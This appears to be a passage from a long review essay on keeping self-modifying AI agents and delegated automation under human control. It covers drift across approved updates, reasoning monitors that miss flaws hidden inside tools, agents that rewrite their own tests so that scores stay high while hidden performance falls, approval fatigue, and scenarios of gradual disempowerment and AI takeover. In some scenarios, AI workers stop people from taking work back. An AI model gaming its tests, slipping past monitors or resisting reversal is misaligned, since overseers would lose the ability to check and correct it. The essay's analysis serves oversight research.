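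*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-modifying personal assistants with unchanged copies on the same tasks. In 3,435 attempts each, the self-modifying agents had 1,105 safety failures (32 percent) and the unchanged copies had 833 (24 percent), so most of the failures would probably have happened without self-modification. The paper also reports a larger gap, 43.9 percent against zero, but this comes from a search for tasks on which the changed agent failed and its copy did not. It shows that such failures exist but is weak evidence of how common they are. The smaller gap may also be somewhat too large, because the same search generated the task versions.

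In one of the failures, an agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request. The tool may have been adequate for the job that prompted it. This is why the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking a change for safety both when an agent stores it and when the agent reuses it.

The remedies tried so far help only partly. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the flaw was inside a tool, because the reasoning can look harmless until the tool runs. Banning self-modification would avoid the problem, but the self-modifying agents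 completed more tasks on the selected tests, 47.2 percent against 35.7 percent for the copies.

### Updates that pass every check

Most organisations compare a new version with the one it replaces, which can hide a gradual decline. Suppose a company accepts any update that scores within 2 percent of its predecessor, and every update loses the full 2 percent. After n updates, the score is 0.98^n times the original, so 20 updates reduce it by about a third even though each one passed the check.

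Now suppose the company also compares each update with the first version and tolerates a total loss of up to 10 percent. The fifth update leaves 90.4 percent of the original score and passes. The sixth would leave 88.6 percent, so the company stops it.

The example shows the worst case the rule allows. Real updates rarely all go the same way, and random gains and losses partly cancel out. But losses can easily add up if each update improves something the company wants, such as speed, and weakens something it tests less carefully, such as caution.

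A fixed baseline also makes the loss easier to measure. Suppose the test has 500 tasks and the agent completes 80 percent of them. A 2 percent loss is 1.6 percentage points, but chance typically shifts the difference between two such tests by about 2.5 points. The company would often miss a loss of this size and sometimes reject a harmless update. A 10 percent loss is 8 points, which is hard to mistake for noise.

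Researchers in medicine described this problem before self-modifying agents existed. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls it bio-creep, a gradual decline through a series of approved changes. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules. Rules that controlled the rate of mistaken approvals limited it without blocking many useful updates, which suggests that a system can be protected against drift and still improve.

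A company also has to avoid freezing the system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes two comparisons for each update. The update must clearly beat the current version on at least one goal, and it must not fall more than a set amount below a fixed reference on any ability the owner wants to protect. The two comparisons need different baselines. If an agent improves by 20 percent and then loses a quarter of its new score, it ends at 90 percent of its original score and still passes the fixed check with a 10 percent tolerance, despite the large loss to its users. Lonkar has tested the scheme only in theory and simulation, so its burden in practice is unknown.

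Neither comparison helps if the score leaves out what matters. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated sushi restaurant where an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the food. Four possible updates reached it with the same score in the same number of steps, but two of them knocked the sushi aside. No threshold on score or number of steps, however strict, can separate those two from the others.

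Their solution is to look for a second update that earns the same score but behaves visibly differently, run both from the same starting point, and have a language model judge which is less safe. They followed 464 small programs through ten rounds of self-modification. The share that became less safe at some point was 30.4 percent with the ordinary check and 0.4 percent with the comparison. Only 7.8 percent of the programs under the ordinary check were still worse at the end, so later updates had undone most of the damage, unlike in the household and web experiments. The comparison achieved much less in more realistic customer-service conversations, where rule violations fell from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations, a difference that could easily be chance.

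### When the tests go out of date

A fixed baseline becomes less informative as the agent's work changes. Suppose a company wrote its tests when an agent only edited files, and the agent now also issues refunds. The agent could match its original score indefinitely while its refunds got worse. A score can also rise without the agent improving, for instance if the test questions end up in its memory.

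Rerunning every old test after each update is a sensible precaution. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system that does this and fails an update if any case gets clearly worse, even if others improve. By the paper's own account, the method finds only the problems its stored cases cover.

An average can hide a serious loss in a few cases, so it matters to check cases individually. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught agents one kind of trading task, then several others, and retested them on the first. With one method, agents lost about 0.5 points more on average than an agent that stored nothing, but 5.2 points more in the worst tenth of cases. With most of the other methods, agents forgot less than the one that stored nothing, so learning new tasks doesn't have to erode old abilities.

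An agent that can edit its own tests is especially dangerous. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), when agents rewrite both their behaviour and their tests, their test results can stay favourable while their performance on hidden tasks declines. In the experiment the survey cites, outside approval reduced the losses. The people who approve updates should therefore keep at least some tests where the agent cannot read or change them.

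Even hidden tests cannot give complete protection. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that every update in a series can raise the test score while lowering true performance. They also proved that no automatic check that always reaches a decision can accept all real improvements and nothing else, if the programs it judges are unrestricted. The proof constructs an update that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either decision is wrong. These results rule out any general promise that a rising score means a better system, but they don't show how often real agents fail this way.

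An agent's logs have a similar limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that two runs may leave identical records even though only one has departed from its goal. A monitor that reads only the records cannot tell the runs apart, and adding more such monitors does not help. For example, an invented reference in a scientific paper looks just like a real one until somebody searches for the cited work.

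Li and colleagues also calculate how often people need to bring in outside information of this kind. Suppose each unit of work, such as one round of editing and testing code, is correct with a probability of at least p when all earlier units were correct. The chance that L units in a row are all correct is then at least p to the power L. To keep that chance above a target t, the longest permissible stretch between checks is

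L = ln t / ln p, rounded down.

If the agent is right 95 percent of the time (p) and the target is 50 percent, the spacing can be up to 13 units. A target of 90 percent allows only 2 units, or 10 if p is 99 percent. Drift lowers p, so a spacing that was safe when the agent was released may be too wide a year later, and the owner has to measure p again from time to time.

Eventually an organisation will want to replace an outdated baseline, and that can reintroduce drift. Suppose it tolerates a 10 percent loss and then adopts the weakened version as its new reference. After four such rounds, performance has fallen to 66 percent of the original (0.9⁴). The company has again lost about a third, even though its baseline looked fixed at every step. Lonkar recommends testing the new reference directly against the old one and adding up the losses permitted at each replacement.

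This is much easier if the organisation has kept a working copy of the old agent as well as its score. It can then run a new test, say for privacy, on both the old and current agents to see whether anything has been lost that the old tests didn't measure. If the agent depends on a model that its developer later withdraws, a stored collection of the old agent's work is a weaker substitute.

### Skill and attention in supervisors

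Engineers noticed long before language models that automation changes the people who supervise it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires skill, but the operator now has few chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that operators may need more skill and training after a plant is automated, especially if the automation rarely fails.

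She was equally doubtful about monitoring. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator also has to judge a system that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator could.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments done since then. It defines complacency as checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and reports that it occurred mostly in people who had other work to do at the same time. In one experiment, volunteers performed simulated flight tasks while a program monitored the engines for faults. The volunteers noticed about a third of the faults the program missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. The problem largely disappeared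 when monitoring was their only task.

Experts as well as beginners became complacent, and practice alone did not overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency mainly as a way of dividing limited attention. Looking elsewhere is reasonable when a system is nearly always right and other work is waiting. The problem is therefore hard to fix by telling people to be careful, and supervision can get worse because the system has improved.

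The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the video during a bowel examination. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

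The doctors found one in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors' unaided detection rate had fallen by about a fifth.

It is less clear that the software caused the fall. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so those examined without the software in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also carried out more examinations in that period, 1,382 in total against 795, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had earlier without it, so either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help or something else had changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built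 over thousands of examinations, though perhaps long enough to lose a habit of searching.

Despite these doubts, the study is valuable because it measured how well the doctors performed without the system. A hospital that recorded only AI-assisted results could not have detected this decline. To detect it, the hospital would also have needed figures from before the software arrived, which many organisations do not collect.

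### Fewer approvals and better-aimed attention

Users of coding agents also supervise differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's early 2026 study, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, the share of the agent's steps that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 percent.

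Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, since someone who approves each action in advance has little reason to interrupt. This is plausible because people who stop reading routine commands may have more attention for the plan or the result, and users reject plans far more often than single commands.

The figures could have other explanations. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's report, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default. Some users may have changed the setting to what they had always wanted. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, in which case the experienced users were more trusting from the start. A higher rate of interruption is reassuring only if people interrupt at the right moments.

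An autonomous system can earn trust. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), a Microsoft engineer's account, describes how AI took over repairs in a large cloud network. At first the AI only made recommendations, which engineers could compare with their own judgment, and 94 percent were accurate. The company then let it act alone on 12 types of incident and extended this to 47 over six months. According to Malik, its actions caused no serious incidents. Granting permission one type of incident at a time, after a measured trial, is much better evidence of earned trust than a user's growing habit of clicking "approve".

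In the same account, Malik warns of "authority creep", in which a system gradually acts outside the area where anyone has tested it, and of "recommendation fatigue", in which engineers ignore a system that advises them too often. He also reports that engineers got back 40 percent of their on-call time. That is a benefit, but by Bainbridge's reasoning it also gives them less practice for the incidents the AI cannot handle. Malik was describing his employer's system, so the record he reports warrants some caution.

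In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones overall. This is the strongest evidence against a purely benign reading, because people who had merely stopped reading harmless requests would still have caught most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

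However, the experiment has a limitation that favours the benign reading. The testers had to approve commands one at a time, a practice many experienced users have given up. The experiment shows that this kind of supervision works badly, but not how well people supervise when they let the agent run and interrupt when necessary. Anthropic was also arguing for its own replacement for command-by-command approval.

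Tired approvers added little to the automatic check in this test. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic reports that people blocked only 6 of those. People therefore caught about 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it caught. Using human approval as a second line of defence would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

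### Signs to track

An organisation can measure whether its supervisors are drifting. The simplest measure is the share of the system's actions that a person reviews. Suppose a team reviews 300 of an agent's 1,500 actions a day. If the agent later takes 15,000 actions a day and the team still reviews 300, the share has fallen from 20 to 2 percent, although the reviewers do as much work as before. It helps to count irreversible actions separately, because a fall in the overall share may be harmless if people still review every deletion and payment.

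Counting reviews doesn't measure their quality, so the organisation also needs to plant errors and record how many the reviewers catch. It can do this safely by changing only the text that reviewers see, as Anthropic did with its testers, so that approving a dangerous command doesn't run it. The errors should vary and look realistic, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test. There also have to be enough errors to detect a change. If reviewers catch 80 percent on average, a trial with 50 planted errors could easily give any result between about 70 and 90 percent, so a small team may have to combine several months of results.

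Reviewers may spot planted errors more easily than the system's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the share of the system's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of independently planted errors that they miss. If they miss 30 percent of the system's errors and 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the planted test makes them look much better than they are. Estimating the share of the system's errors that they miss takes more work, because somebody has to thoroughly re-examine a sample of approved actions. The ratio is also useful for AI reviewers, which may share the blind spots of the model they check. People can pick up those blind spots too if they read the machine's verdict first, so Ghanem would count them as independent only if they form their own view before reading it.

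Finally, the organisation should measure what people can do without the system. Once a quarter, a software team could repair a fault without its coding agent and record the time taken and any mistakes. The September outage of Anthropic's services gave many teams an unplanned trial of this kind, though only for an hour. In medicine, withholding a useful aid could harm patients, so doctors might work from recorded examinations instead. The organisation should take the first measurement before it introduces the system, because a later baseline may already include some loss of skill.

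These measurements are most useful together. If people review fewer actions but catch as many planted errors as before and still work well unaided, the lighter workload is probably justified. If they catch fewer errors, the organisation should reduce the agent's permissions or change how people review its work, because asking them to concentrate harder is unlikely to be enough. If they still catch errors but can no longer do the work themselves, they can stop the system but not take over from it, so the organisation needs to revise any emergency plan that relies on manual work or give people more training to carry it out.

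Here too, the comparison has to be with a fixed starting point. A team whose catch rate falls by 2 percent each quarter will see little change from one report to the next, but after five years it will miss a third of what it used to catch.

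## Judging whether many small delegations add up to lost control

A company can compare its agent and its reviewers with their past results, but nobody has a comparable record of how much control people have over their society. Firms, public offices and households decide separately what to hand over to machines, and each decision can be sensible even if together they leave people with less say over how they live. The writers who worry most about this rely largely on argument, because they have little to measure yet.

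### Butler's letter and Christiano's essay

The worry is older than computers. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed the writer Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which described machines as a new kingdom of life developing much faster than plants or animals. "Day by day we are becoming more subservient to them", Butler wrote, because more and more people spent their lives tending machines. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, treated without cruelty and probably better off than before.

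People can depend on machines in general and still control each one. A city could not destroy its water pumps without disaster, but its residents can still replace the pumps, change the company that runs them or vote out the council. Butler's test for lost control is therefore too strict. He proposed, perhaps not quite seriously, that people should destroy every machine at once, and argued that if they could not, their servitude had already begun.

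He also gave a reason for optimism. Machines needed people to build, feed and repair them, so the interests of people and machines were inseparable, at least until machines could reproduce without help. Much of the modern argument is about what happens when machines no longer need people.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a slow loss of control, and thought that things would probably not go wrong through a sudden attack by a malicious AI. He argued that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure. It can find ways to reduce the number of reported crimes, but it is much less useful for preventing crime, because nobody can quickly score the result. Machine learning widens this gap, since it can search through an enormous number of strategies for improving a figure. A police force that relied on it might at first reduce complaints by doing better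 work, and eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints.

For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But each correction requires somebody to understand the system, which becomes harder as the system grows more complex. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time. A country that slowed down sharply would fall behind economically and militarily.

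The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Performing well in training would help such a system gain influence, so developers might select it without knowing its goals. It would be useful and look harmless until a war or some other shock caused so many automated systems to fail at once that people could not recover. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders find that their orders are ignored. He added that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from small failures.

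In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Christiano said that the gradual stage of this kind of failure might seem quite brief to an onlooker, with perhaps about a year between the loss of control and an open takeover. He also said that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the essay describes the form he thought failure would most likely take if it happened.

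### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues at greater length that people could lose control gradually, even if no AI system seeks power. It begins with why institutions serve people. Voting and consumer choice are two reasons, but institutions also need people to function. Employers need workers, companies need customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. For example, a government has to take some account of a crowd that its soldiers might refuse to fire on.

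AI could remove the need for people one role at a time, and competition pushes companies and governments to let it. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better and more cheaply loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on slow human decisions may fear falling behind a rival. Nobody has to want the overall result for it to happen, and a manager who refuses to take part may lose the company's customers without changing that result.

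In the economy, people who no longer earn wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. In culture, people have always created, copied and dropped ideas, which limits how far a culture can move against their interests, but that limit weakens if AI writes much of the material and selects what people see. A state needs less from its citizens if it collects its revenue from automated companies and enforces its laws with automated systems. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of their governments depend little on taxpayers and are not very responsive to them.

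People normally use one of these systems to correct another. They elect governments that regulate companies, or support newspapers that expose governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence in the three systems would instead reinforce one another. Wealthy automated companies could pay for lobbying and for media, which would influence voters and weaken the laws that restrain the companies. The process would end in a form of lock-in, in which people could no longer regain their influence or trying to do so would require too great a sacrifice.

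The argument depends heavily on its first step, and there is evidence against the strongest version of that step. Governments spend a great deal on pensioners, children and people too ill to work, although they don't need these people's labour. A proponent could answer that pensioners vote and that children have parents who work and pay taxes. Norway is harder to explain, because its government continued to answer to its citizens after the country became rich from oil, probably in part because it had built democratic institutions long before. Laws and habits can apparently outlast the need that helped to create them, though nobody knows for how long, or whether they would survive if a government stopped needing nearly everyone at once.

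### Accumulating damage and natural selection

The philosopher Kasirzadeh makes a related argument, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis of an open AI takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario, which include manipulation, attacks on digital security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

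The two accounts imply different warning signs. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society becomes fragile, so a government worried about this would check its reserves, its backup systems and how quickly it recovers from small shocks. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, institutions may run extremely well while taking less and less account of people. An automated electricity grid might pass every test of resilience even though residents could no longer influence whose supply it protects in a shortage.

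In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gives a reason to expect the competitive step. Natural selection needs only variation, some way for traits to persist, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because they differ from one another, developers build new ones from successful old ones, and the systems that win customers spread. Hendrycks concludes that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI that replaces people, and may favour AI that deceives or gains power over them. If he is right, careful developers cannot prevent this on their own, because their systems would lose ground to less careful ones.

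Selection can also produce obedience, as dog breeders have shown. Butler himself thought that machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals were shaped by natural selection. The traits that spread depend on what the people choosing can observe. Competition should favour AI systems that follow instructions if customers can tell which ones do, but it favours systems that merely seem to if customers can judge only by appearances. Much of Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on how well people can check what AI does.

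### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this problem. It compares the cost of automating a task, which falls quickly as computing improves, with the cost of verifying the result, which falls slowly because it requires the time of people with experience. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work, with the names that Catalini and colleagues use:

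| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As automation gets cheaper, work moves from the bottom row to the top. The danger is in the top right, where an agent can do the work for almost nothing but nobody can afford to check it.

A company might still use unchecked work if other people bear most of the loss from errors. Suppose a company sells technical reports, and one in 50 contains a serious error that costs the company $200 and other people $3,000. A check costs $20 per report and catches every error. Without the check, the company's expected loss is $4 per report, so it saves $16 by not checking. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $64 per report, more than three times the cost of the check. Catalini and colleagues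 call this kind of hidden cost to others a "Trojan Horse" externality.

Firms have long been tempted to skip checking work, and the temptation grows as the work becomes cheaper to produce. Suppose checking a report costs $20. Skipping the check lowers a firm's total costs by 17 percent if a person writes the report for $100, but by 95 percent if an AI system writes it for $1. A firm that kept checking could perhaps survive the first difference, but would struggle with the second unless its customers could see that they were paying for checked work.

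Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates this work trains fewer future checkers. Meanwhile, senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. These economic pressures would weaken supervision in addition to the complacency and loss of skill that psychologists find in individual supervisors. Catalini and colleagues treat "human in the loop" supervision, in which a person approves or corrects the machine's work, as a temporary arrangement that competition will gradually end.

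The conclusion is plausible for work whose quality takes years to judge, but checking may depend less on people than it does in the model. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers create false confidence because they share the blind spots of the systems they check. That risk is real, but an imperfect automatic check can still be better than a person. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous ones than the human testers did. Catalini and colleagues don't consider the bad outcome inevitable. They recommend investing in tools for checking and adopting liability rules that make firms pay for the damage they cause. In the example, a firm that also had to pay the other people's $3,000 would save $44 per report by checking.

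### What a million and a half conversations show

The best data so far come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the classifications were within one step of a human rating on a four-step scale, so the results are a rough guide rather than exact rates.

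The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation usually doesn't reveal someone's real values or what they did afterwards, so the main figures are counts of conversations that could cause such harm, such as those in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or wrote every message in a user's romantic relationship.

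Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. These last cases were mostly people who sent a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretted it. The 0.048 and 0.018 percent figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. At the measured rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

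About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

The trend is less certain than the rates. Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so the increase cannot be entirely due to people discussing those subjects more often.

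A change in who gives ratings, or why, could still raise the share of rated conversations that are worrying. Suppose 1,000 users leave ratings, 500 of them because the model made a basic mistake, and 20 of the other conversations are worrying. The worrying share is 2 percent. If a better model reduces the ratings about basic mistakes to 100 and nothing else changes, the share rises to 3.3 percent. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and do not claim to know the cause. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 but had fallen again by the end of the period.

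Users also rated the worrying conversations higher than average. This fits the competitive step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a company that trained its model only to please users could make the problem worse without intending to. Users who showed regret gave lower ratings, which suggests that people object when they notice the harm.

None of this measures whether society is losing control. The study examines individual users' conversations with one company's chatbot, one at a time. Under its definition, someone who understands the world accurately and acts on their own values counts as empowered, even if they have no influence over their employer or government. The definition also leaves out most loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, and who therefore isn't counted as disempowered.

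Software development, one of the fields where AI is taking over work most quickly, made up about 40 percent of the conversations and had some of the lowest rates. Programmers could hand over nearly all their work in conversations that the study would classify as harmless. The rates could therefore stay low while people lost influence over the economy. They could also rise because lonely people confided in chatbots more often, which would have no effect on who governs. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection between the rates and lost control. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI distorts what those teams produce, important work could move away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

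### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In the two he examines most closely, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse and the public mostly watches. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters demanded rules on AI during their 2023 labour dispute. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI differently, which makes a uniform global decline less likely. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", that redirects the technology before it arrives.

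Jedlička's criticism that such scenarios assume unhindered progress applies to some better than others. In a model he discusses, Ishizaki and Sugiyama openly assume that nothing except limited resources will disrupt progress. Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways for governments to intervene, as Jedlička acknowledges, but he thinks they say too little about organised resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that resistance works best against people who need something from those resisting. Screenwriters could bargain because studios needed scripts. If AI wrote acceptable scripts, a strike would save the studio money. Jedlička reports them arguing that a government with automated police would likewise have less to fear from a revolt. He admits that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that an uprising can strengthen the existing order if the government suppresses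 it. Resistance therefore faces a political form of Collingridge's dilemma. It has the best chance early, while employers and governments still depend on people, but at that stage few people may feel they have lost anything.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic because they expect the change to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they operate. The last stage is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so people have time to see problems and adjust. They also expect many jobs to shift to supervising AI, much as factory workers moved from manual work to running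 machines.

Recent experience partly supports both sides. AI's share of new code at Google has tripled since October 2024, a far faster pace than electrification's. But people at Google DeepMind still play a substantial part in most changes before they take effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Software is an unusually easy case because its makers understand AI and can test much of the result automatically. Hospitals and courts will probably adopt AI more slowly.

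A believer in gradual disempowerment can accept all of this and still worry, because slow adoption gives people more time to correct mistakes but doesn't change what competition rewards. Catalini and colleagues dispute the prediction about supervision jobs most directly, since in their model firms have a growing incentive to cut supervision. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a simulation in which an irreversible loss of human capacity occurs after 15 to 20 years without safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions, and after 25 to 35 years with them. This is weak evidence, because the simulation builds in the harmful feedback loops whose existence is in dispute. Even in that model, the safeguards would give people at least five more years to try something better.

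### Whether aligned AI would help

Another objection is that people would have AI to help them. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, raised it in the discussion of *What failure looks like*. He thought a long, slow decline with partly helpful AI would be unstable. If people had fairly well aligned AI, they would immediately use it to align AI better and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media. If they had already lost the power to undo such harms, they would soon lose nearly everything else.

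Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its user does not align the whole economy or state with people in general. Better advice is most valuable to people who still have some power to act on it. An honest assistant to a chief executive might correctly advise replacing the staff because competitors are doing so. An honest assistant to one of the staff could explain what was happening and draft a good letter of complaint, but it could not make the company need that person again.

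This reply is strong against the claim that alignment solves the problem automatically, but weaker against the claim that aligned AI would help people act together. Participants would gladly avoid many of the harmful choices in the argument if they could trust the others to do the same. AI could help them negotiate agreements to do so and check that everyone keeps them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI representatives that would defend people's interests, along with stronger democratic institutions and taxes on revenue from AI. The disagreement is then about whether people would have trustworthy AI of this kind, and use it together, before they had lost much of their bargaining power. There is very little evidence on that yet.

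### Who could take the work back

Delegation by itself is not a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that after delegating, people may still have effective decision rights, possible replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. To check this in a particular case, one can ask who could reverse the delegation, what people would have to give up to do so, and whether anyone would still have a reason to reverse it.

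A city might let an AI system decide applications for housing support. The head of the housing office may have the authority to return the work to human caseworkers at any time, but using it requires access to the case records, a contract that allows the city to leave, and enough knowledge to judge whether the system is doing badly. If only the supplier has these things, the head of the office has little control. Moving a small share of cases back to caseworkers for a week would quickly show whether this is the case.

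Going back usually gets harder with time. Suppose the system replaces 100 caseworkers, and each year 15 percent of those still available to return become unavailable. After five years, about 44 are left. If applications have doubled because applying became so easy, the city now needs 200 caseworkers and has to find and train 156. The city could have reversed the delegation in a few weeks at the start, but doing so now would take perhaps a year or more, although nobody decided to make it harder.

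Many delegations can also be reversible one at a time but not together. Suppose 20 cities adopt similar systems, and each plans to hire 50 temporary caseworkers if its system fails, all from the same agency, which has only 100. Any two cities could carry out their plans at once, but a fault that affected all 20 would leave 18 with none. Checking each city separately would not reveal this, so somebody, probably the national government, has to add up the plans. Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures for whole countries, such as AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and ordinary capital, and AI's part in making laws and producing culture.

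Even an affordable reversal will happen only if someone with the power to order it wants it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no alternative, the AI workers could stop them from taking the work back, and almost everyone active in the economy, counting the AI workers, would oppose the attempt. Milder opposition could appear in the housing office long before that. The head of the office sees shorter queues and lower costs, while the applicants whom the system wrongly refuses have a strong reason to want human staff back but little power. Their complaints can still change the decision if they can appeal to a court or if enough of them vote.

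It is also possible that nobody wants to go back because the system works well, as useful delegation should. But people in the office could be just as satisfied with a system that harms people whose complaints nobody hears. To find out, the city could give a random sample of refused applications to experienced caseworkers who don't report to the office and don't know what the system decided, then publish how often they disagree with the system.

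## Calculating the best pace

A city with a new AI system may know roughly what it would learn from a trial and how much harder it would be to go back afterward, but it still has to weigh one against the other. Economists and philosophers have built models to calculate this trade-off. They disagree about whether people should speed up or slow down, mostly because they make different assumptions about where the danger arises and how people find out about it.

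### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with change

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up as long as people stay in a dangerous situation. A country that keeps nuclear missiles on alert, for instance, runs some risk of accidental war every year. Step risk comes from a particular transition, such as switching on a system that nobody has run before, and waiting alone does not reduce it. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) calls step risk "transition risk", a term from the philosopher Toby Ord.

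Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds the two together for a company that is developing ever more capable AI:

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

F is the capability of the company's best model, and h(F) is the danger per month of operating a model that capable. The company spends t′(F) months per unit of capability, and each further unit adds a danger of k(F). The total hazard is H = ∫h(F)t′(F)dF + ∫k(F)dF, where the first integral is the state risk and the second is the step risk. The chance of a catastrophe along the way is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down increases t′(F), which appears only in the first integral, so it adds state risk but does not change step risk.

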